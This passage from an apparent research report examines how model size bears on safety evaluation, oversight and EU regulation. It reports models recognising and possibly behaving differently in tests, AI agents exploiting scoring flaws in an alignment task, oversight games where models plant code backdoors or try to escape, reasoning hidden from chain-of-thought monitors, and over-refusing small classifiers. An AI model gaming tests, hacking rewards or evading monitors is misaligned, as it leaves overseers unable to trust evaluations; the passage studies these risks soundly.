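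Small models predicted rankings on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, with much less compute than on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense. Rankings on SocialIQA, which covers social situations, were hard to predict at every size. The same small experiments could therefore lead a developer to choose data well for one skill and badly for another.

Rankings are more likely than scores to hold at another size. If two datasets give scores of 30% and 35% in small models and 60% and 70% in larger ones, the small models correctly predict which dataset will score higher, but not the scores themselves. Safety rankings may be harder to predict than capability rankings. Chang and colleagues' comparisons of vulnerability were right 76.6% of the time, even though they used models that were already the target size. The 150-million-parameter models predicted capability rankings correctly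 about as often for models nearly seven times their size. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Researchers can look for it by searching the model's reasoning and replies for statements that it is being tested. They can also show the model transcripts and ask which ones are tests, as Li and colleagues did. With open-weight models, researchers can train a probe, a simple formula for predicting whether the model is in a test or real use from the numbers it computes internally.

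*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In each layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers for prompts that suggested a test and subtracted the average for prompts that suggested real use. They then scored each new prompt by how far it lay along that difference. The best layer's AUROC moved further from 0.5, which is chance level, as size increased, and the researchers concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size.

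The evidence for a general law is weak. The sample included only two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and the researchers left out Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, because they suspected the models had been trained on test data. Manek used a similar method with more sizes per family. In Qwen2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek's checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test. Picking the best layer may also favour larger models slightly, since they usually have more layers and so more chances for one to score high by chance.

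When models are asked whether a prompt is a test, larger ones tend to answer more accurately, but the trend is weak. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Those with 2 billion or fewer scored close to chance, and AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Some models had mainly learned to recognize the format of benchmark questions. When the team varied the format and purpose of the prompts independently, the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

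Frontier models did better in Li and colleagues' test, where twelve models scored from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model in each closed family scored highest, so any effect of size is mixed with the effect of newer training. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the scores for real use, because every model rated Claude's writing as more like real use. Asking the question may also make a model suspicious. AUROC corrects for this only if suspicion rises equally for tests and real use, and the method assumes that models answer honestly.

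Measures of whether a model recognizes a test often disagree. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate tests from real use in all six open models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions gave no sign of awareness, and a probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. A reply that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares such mentions in safety tests and in real use, gives the same warning about its own measure.

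Developers now report evaluation awareness as a limit on their own safety tests. Anthropic described it as significant in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always state it, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it much more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that such mentions were more frequent than in recent models on one measure, but that audits with Petri suggested the opposite. The problem also affects smaller models. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said that it recognised them. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model for the same reason.

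Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. But the model may simply suspect a test more often when the hazard is obvious, and in one episode it suspected a test but still carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on their answers.

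Nayan and colleagues' experiment with framings shows why such results are hard to interpret. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt included a statement that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it included a statement that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful in response to any comment on the stakes, rather than to being assessed in particular.

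If a model does behave well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise reveal how it would behave in real use. Suppose recognition prevents failures in a share a of the trials. A clean result in 300 trials then limits the failure rate in real use to about

1% / (1 − a)

Although both models had the same perfect score, the limit is 1.1% for a small model with a = 10% and 5% for a large model with a = 80%. These shares are invented, and AUROC can't provide real ones because it doesn't measure how often recognition changes behaviour. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, since a model may act more recklessly if it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences.

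A trend across sizes can be misleading. In Kaplan's figures, misalignment scores improved from Claude Haiku 5.5 to the larger Fable 5.2. If the larger models were also better at recognising the audits, some of that improvement might not appear in real use.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed far more awareness of being tested in traditional tests than in real traffic, while in simulated deployments all three measures were within 2.6 times their real-traffic levels. Testers can also suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and then repeat the audit, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. That requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for the largest closed models.

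## Can a small model supervise a large one?

Tests before release may not show how a large model will behave in use, so developers also want a monitor, a second model or program that checks the first one's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions. A small monitor needs little enough computation to read everything. One with 8 billion parameters needs about 2% as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 405 billion. With the same amount of computation, a second copy of the large model could read only one conversation in 50. Even if that copy never made a mistake, it would find only 2% of the harmful conversations, far fewer than a small monitor that read them all and recognised half.

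A small model may also be easier to trust. If it is too weak to carry out a hidden plan or recognise a test, its good behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it will behave in use. But the same weakness may prevent it from understanding what the large model is doing. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

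### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers supervise assistants during training partly through human judgements of their answers. This becomes a problem once a model can do things its judges can't evaluate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human judges.

They first trained the small model on a task with correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

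PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and C is the ceiling, the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had been trained on correct answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with open models, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. The supervisors averaged 79.2% over 15 language tasks, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The PGR for these averages is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46.

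A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the labels mainly need to indicate which of its abilities to use. The supervisor can also contribute knowledge of its own. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On language tasks, much larger students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

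The third task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, using data from ChatGPT's training. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task most resembles how developers train assistants, so the result suggests that supervising them with a small model may work poorly.

Much of the lost performance came from students copying their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. The added term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but slightly hurt smaller students. Training a series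 of models, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but not on the chatbot task.

Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiment may be easier than the problem it stands in for. The strong models were trained on a lot of human writing about these tasks, but a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It might also be better at imitating its human judges, including their errors.

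Later work has found further conditions for success. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students usually use less of their ability when their supervisor labels examples unlike those it learned from. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated, and that developers should not train the student on the supervisor's labels for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a way to learn which of the supervisor's labels to trust, because students trained with earlier methods still performed worse than models trained on correct answers.

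The highest reported PGR comes from a much smaller gap in size. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. AI agents built with Claude then reached 0.97 after another five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's fuller account says the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't expected. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production. A PGR of 0.97 on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a large commercial model.

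### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Other researchers have studied oversight without any training, as a contest between two models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

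p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat below some minimum level of general ability, rise in a straight line above it and level off once a model plays as well as possible. The slopes of the lines show which side benefits more from greater general ability. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the most capable model is 400 points above the first overseer in general rating.

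| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden enemy among them | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw planted in a program | Helps both sides, the planter more | 10.0% |
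| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps the overseer, hardly the AI | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. In Debate it levels off near 50%, which is what a judge would score by picking sides at random, so 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight.

These estimates assume the best number of steps in nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Against a model 400 points more capable, its chance of success is 50% with one step. With two steps of 200 points, the chance is 76% at each step and 58% overall, while three steps give 56% overall. If the overseer starts without an advantage, extra steps reduce its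 chance, from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

The figures in the table are extrapolations from 14 models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. Within that range, overseers did better at Backdoor Code than the 10% estimate suggests, since even the strongest planters did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. Stronger models planted more working flaws, but those flaws were no harder to find.

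A rating gap is also different from a size gap. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 72B had almost the same general rating (1192 and 1187), although Qwen2 has eight times as many parameters. The games were simple, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to. The slopes are therefore more useful than the exact percentages for identifying tasks on which oversight may fail to keep up.

### Dedicated safety classifiers

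Many monitors have a narrower task than the overseers in these games. A safety classifier only has to decide whether a message is harmful, and developers can train a small model specifically for that. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open classifiers with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. In both families with two official sizes, the smaller classifier had the higher overall accuracy:

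| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because 65% of the prompts were harmful. A program that flagged every prompt would score 64.7%, better than all four ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard models in the table. If harmful and harmless prompts are given equal weight as groups, the smaller LlamaGuard scores 60.9% and the larger one 59.6%, so most of the smaller model's lead disappears. ShieldGemma 2B still leads the 9B version by 5.5 points.

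In ordinary use, most messages are harmless, so false alarms matter much more. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages were harmful, the smaller LlamaGuard would catch 576 of them and wrongly flag about 35,500 harmless ones. The larger one would catch only 218 and wrongly flag about 2,700, so a developer could reasonably reject both.

ShieldGemma's result also depends on how the prompt is worded. Across seven prompt templates, the 2B model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a spread far larger than its lead over the 9B model. Young didn't repeat this test on the 9B model, so a different template might have put the 9B model ahead.

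On the 145 prompts that Young wrote or collected for the study, the order of the two ShieldGemma models reversed, with 27.6% for 2B and 29.7% for 9B, though a difference that small could be chance. LlamaGuard 3 1B kept its lead, at 51.0% against 24.8%, but 135 of these prompts were harmful, which again favours a classifier that flags more. Every classifier was less accurate on these prompts than on those from public datasets, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. It may have learned the style of the public prompts, or seen some of them in training.

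Young's results therefore show that a larger classifier isn't automatically better, though they don't establish that smaller ones are better. They also show that training matters a great deal, since Qwen3Guard and the larger LlamaGuard have the same number of parameters. Classifiers built from chat models can also fail in a way that simpler filters can't, by answering the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses.

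### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions, so the second model could catch 90% of the first one's errors. The two would be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance alone. A standard measure of similarity, error consistency, counts agreement beyond that level:

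k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are instead right or wrong together on 95% of questions, k is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72. Each is then wrong alone on 2.5% of questions, and both are wrong on 7.5%. The second model can now catch only a quarter of the first one's errors, although its own accuracy hasn't changed.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and the probability they assign to each option. They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate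 on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Part of that correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with 7 to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with 32 to 72 billion. The smaller judges were therefore more prone to favour similar models, which is a disadvantage if they are used as inexpensive monitors.

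In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students trained by a weaker supervisor also improved less on tasks where their errors were already similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. A small model from the same family may be the most convenient monitor for a large one, but a model from another developer might catch more of its errors.

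Finding a different enough model may get harder as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the errors of more capable models overlapped more. The study didn't directly measure the overlap between a small monitor and a much larger model, and it used only multiple-choice tests. Similarity might also accompany poor oversight without causing it. This is hard to test because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

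### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. A monitor that reads these steps may detect a plan to cheat that isn't visible in the finished work. This could especially help a weak monitor, because following an explanation is often easier than working out a solution.

A model's written steps may leave out some of what affects its answer. A small model may have to write out several lines to multiply two numbers, while a larger one can produce the result directly. Larger models usually have more layers, so they can do more computation between written words. Models' replies also rarely mentioned a test, even when probes could distinguish tests from real use.

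OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as pretraining improves, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He proposes limiting development until developers reach a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (see "Is size a sound basis for regulation?").

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan accepts part of this argument. According to IT之家, he agrees that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. But he argues that developers can make independent monitors more capable in proportion to the models they watch, which would help catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted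 test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

Scaling a monitor in proportion to the model it supervises keeps its relative cost constant. At a ratio of 1 to 50, a dense model with 2 trillion parameters would need a monitor with 40 billion. Whether detection keeps up depends on the task. If both sides gain equally in general ability, the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured imply that overseers would do better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames but worse in Backdoor Code. A larger monitor is also harder to vouch for, which weakens one of the reasons for using a small one.

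None of those games measured how readable a model's reasoning was. Kaplan's answer is strongest for misconduct that leaves other evidence, such as a changed file or an unauthorised connection, because a monitor can look for it even if the reasoning never mentions it. It is weaker for deliberately bad advice, where the only sign of intent might be in reasoning that the model didn't write down. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to have the same monitor check models of several sizes from one family on the same tasks, and compare its detection rates with and without the written reasoning.

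### Models on the user's own device

All these methods are easiest to use when the model runs in a data centre, where its provider can place a monitor between the model and its users. When a model runs entirely on a phone or laptop, the provider normally sees neither the requests nor the answers, so any monitor has to run on the same device.

Even a small monitor adds substantial overhead when the model it checks is also small. A classifier with 1 billion parameters adds about 0.25% to the arithmetic per token of a 405-billion-parameter model, but 59% to that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, the classifier also needs at least 0.5 GB of memory, compared with about 1 GB for a model like LFM3-1.7B.

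Accuracy is also a problem. LlamaGuard 3 1B is small enough for many phones, but it flagged 35.9% of the harmless prompts in Young's test. In a data centre, a larger model or a person could review the flagged messages, but on a phone the classifier's decision is usually final. An assistant that relied on it there would refuse about a third of harmless requests like those in the test. Raising the threshold for a refusal would reduce these false alarms but let more harmful requests through.

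When someone reports a new problem with a hosted model, the provider can search its records, estimate how common the problem is and change the model for everyone. The provider of a downloaded model also can't count failures it doesn't see, so it has to rely on tests, user reports and whatever data users agree to share. It can publish a corrected version, but users who don't install it will still have the fault, and copies of open weights can remain in use indefinitely.

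More of the protection therefore has to be built into the model before release. Training it to reason only about suspicious requests suits a phone better than adding a separate classifier, which would be a second model to keep in memory. Some assistants handle simple requests on the device and send harder ones to a larger model in a data centre. Their providers can monitor the requests that leave the phone, but not the small model's answers.

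## How does the law treat models of different sizes?

The European Union and several American states regulate AI models partly by size, which they measure by training compute rather than parameters. Some models with under a billion parameters exceed the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The highest, 10^26 FLOP, is more than Meta used to train the largest Llama 3. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024.

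Some of the Act's rules depend on what an AI system does, whatever its size. Systems for employment, education and credit assessment, for example, count as high-risk. The duties for such systems apply from December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A 300-million-parameter model that ranks job applicants could be subject to these duties. The Act also has two tiers of rules for models themselves.

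### General-purpose models

The first tier covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can't measure these qualities directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

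The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. But the threshold doesn't sort models by parameter count. Among the Commission's own examples, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens is below it, at 7.5 × 10^22. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the threshold and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

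The test depends only on what a model can produce, so a vision-language model qualifies because it writes text, not because it reads images. The European Commission gives language the most weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses but can still qualify.

A model that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or sharpening images, isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify as general-purpose. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

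The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties at this tier. The provider (the company or person that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other documentation to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU need a representative inside it. None of these duties requires the provider to test whether the model is dangerous.

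### Models with systemic risk

The second tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce any risks on a European scale. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their infrastructure against theft and cyberattack.

A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Since providers plan their compute in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

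A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider has to meet the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The model is compared with "the most advanced models", which keep improving while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed, so the provider of an older model just above the threshold has a stronger case each year.

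The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This is the main way for a small model to enter the second tier. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include parameters, dataset size, training compute and modalities, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, specify both input and output modalities, and add the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

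The ability to take images or sound doesn't matter at the first tier, but it can count towards designation. Designation depends on an overall assessment, with no fixed weight for any modality. One numerical threshold in the criteria is unrelated to training. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model small enough to run on a phone could reach that threshold more easily than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

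A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Under Article 52, as copied by Holistic AI, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current.

### How to count the compute

The guidelines define training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts nearly everything that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

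Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on text written by a 405-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher writes a trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the three amounts of computation involved are:

generating the text: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

training the student on the tenth it keeps: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

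training the teacher in the first place: 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Only the second amount counts towards the 10^23 test. The first two count towards 10^25, and the first includes the nine-tenths of the text that the developer discarded. The third never counts, because the European Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. If it counted, the student would exceed 10^25. The compute used to generate the synthetic text also doesn't count if that text is publicly available, so a developer could lower its total by using a public dataset instead of a private one.

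Providers can also leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines don't list the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but they seem to fall under the general rule of counting whatever improves the model's capabilities.

If a developer builds a new model from the weights of an old one, the computation used to train those weights counts towards the 10^25 threshold. This should apply to a pretrained image encoder attached to a language model, and to a small model made by pruning a large one. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have very different totals if one is a pruned large model and the other is a new model distilled from a large one.

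Low-precision arithmetic earns no discount, since every operation counts equally. Providers can estimate the total from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running at 50%:

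200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Either kind of estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. Inkling's pretraining used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so an estimate within that margin could fall on either side of the threshold. Post-training adds more compute, which moves the total further above the threshold.

### Four models classified

The formula C = 6ND is enough to place most models. The last column of this table shows how much training text each model would need to reach the next threshold, which for the largest model is the 10^26 FLOP used in American state laws:

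| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU tier by compute | Tokens needed to reach the next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Below both | 17 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose | 208 trillion |
| Mixture-of-experts, 3 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10^23 | General-purpose | 556 trillion |
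| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | 41 trillion |

The first model falls below 10^23 only because its training was relatively short. Some developers already train models of this size on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as this model would need to cross that threshold. The second and third models are far below 10^25, and no developer is known to have trained a language model on 200 trillion tokens. Pretraining alone is therefore very unlikely to put a small model in the second tier.

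The calculation for the mixture-of-experts model uses active parameters. The European Commission gives the 6ND formula with total parameters, but only for some dense models. Its more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so experts that don't run in a pass aren't counted. Counting all the parameters wouldn't change this model's tier. If it had 30 billion in total, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10^24, still below 10^25. Counting all of Inkling's parameters would raise its estimate to 2.6 × 10^26.

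The second and fourth rows match the smallest and largest of the original Llama 3 models. Meta released both before August 2025, so under the Act's transition rules it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta might also have a good case for removing the largest from the second tier, since its capabilities are well behind those of the leading models of late 2026.

### Modified and compressed models

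Many small models in use are modified versions of someone else's model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Compute for both the original training and ordinary further training is proportional to the number of parameters, so further training passes the limit when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. The limit is 5 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table and 5.2 trillion for the 405-billion-parameter one.

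Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to meeting this test. The experiment that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned used only 6,000 training examples. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the test as "primarily forward-looking".

The limit can be lower if the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. If Meta had kept the details of its 8-billion-parameter model secret, a company could have become a provider after training the model on about 0.7 trillion more tokens, instead of 5 trillion.

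A modifier that does become a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the second tier's duties, including notification.

When the original provider makes the changes, the Commission treats everything after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider therefore can't move a model with systemic risk to a lower tier by quantising it to fit on a phone. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the guidelines cover smaller variants of a general-purpose model in general. The guidelines are less clear about a small model that the provider distils from a large one but that has its own pretraining run. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but leave the large model's training out of the compute count.

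### Open-source models and smaller firms

Providers of open-source models don't have to write the two sets of technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. These exemptions don't apply to second-tier models, so the provider of an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3 doesn't get them if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP.

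To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the weights, let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and not charge for access. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires such permission above 700 million monthly users. Liquid AI's licence for LFM3 would probably fail too, because of its revenue limit on commercial use. Licences can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

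Relief for small firms is separate and mostly doesn't concern models. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended several concessions for small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, the next size up (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These firms can use a simplified documentation form for high-risk systems, and their quality controls can be proportionate to their size.

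The Omnibus did not change the two model tiers or the duties attached to them. So a start-up that trains an 8-billion-parameter model using more than 10^23 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google would for the same model.

The difference is clearest in the maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a small mid-cap now faces a fine of at most €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is lower. For breaches of the model rules, the limit is the higher of those two amounts. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million in the first case and €15 million in the second.

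The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that it can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. The scientific panel that can trigger a designation has 60 members and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

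### Where the EU's review of its threshold stands

The 10^23 test appears only in guidelines, which the Commission can revise by itself. The 10^25 threshold is in Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Under that article, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms or hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. Either can extend this period to six months.

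By mid-2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025 on its plans. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was among the lower-priority items.

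*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold in April 2026. Tens of models were then expected to pass it within months. The Omnibus kept the Commission's power to change the threshold but left the threshold itself unchanged. In November 2026, Holistic AI's copy of Article 51 still gave 10^25 and described the text as unchanged since its adoption.

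Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for both Inkling and the largest Llama 3. The Commission could still designate them individually.

### American states and other countries

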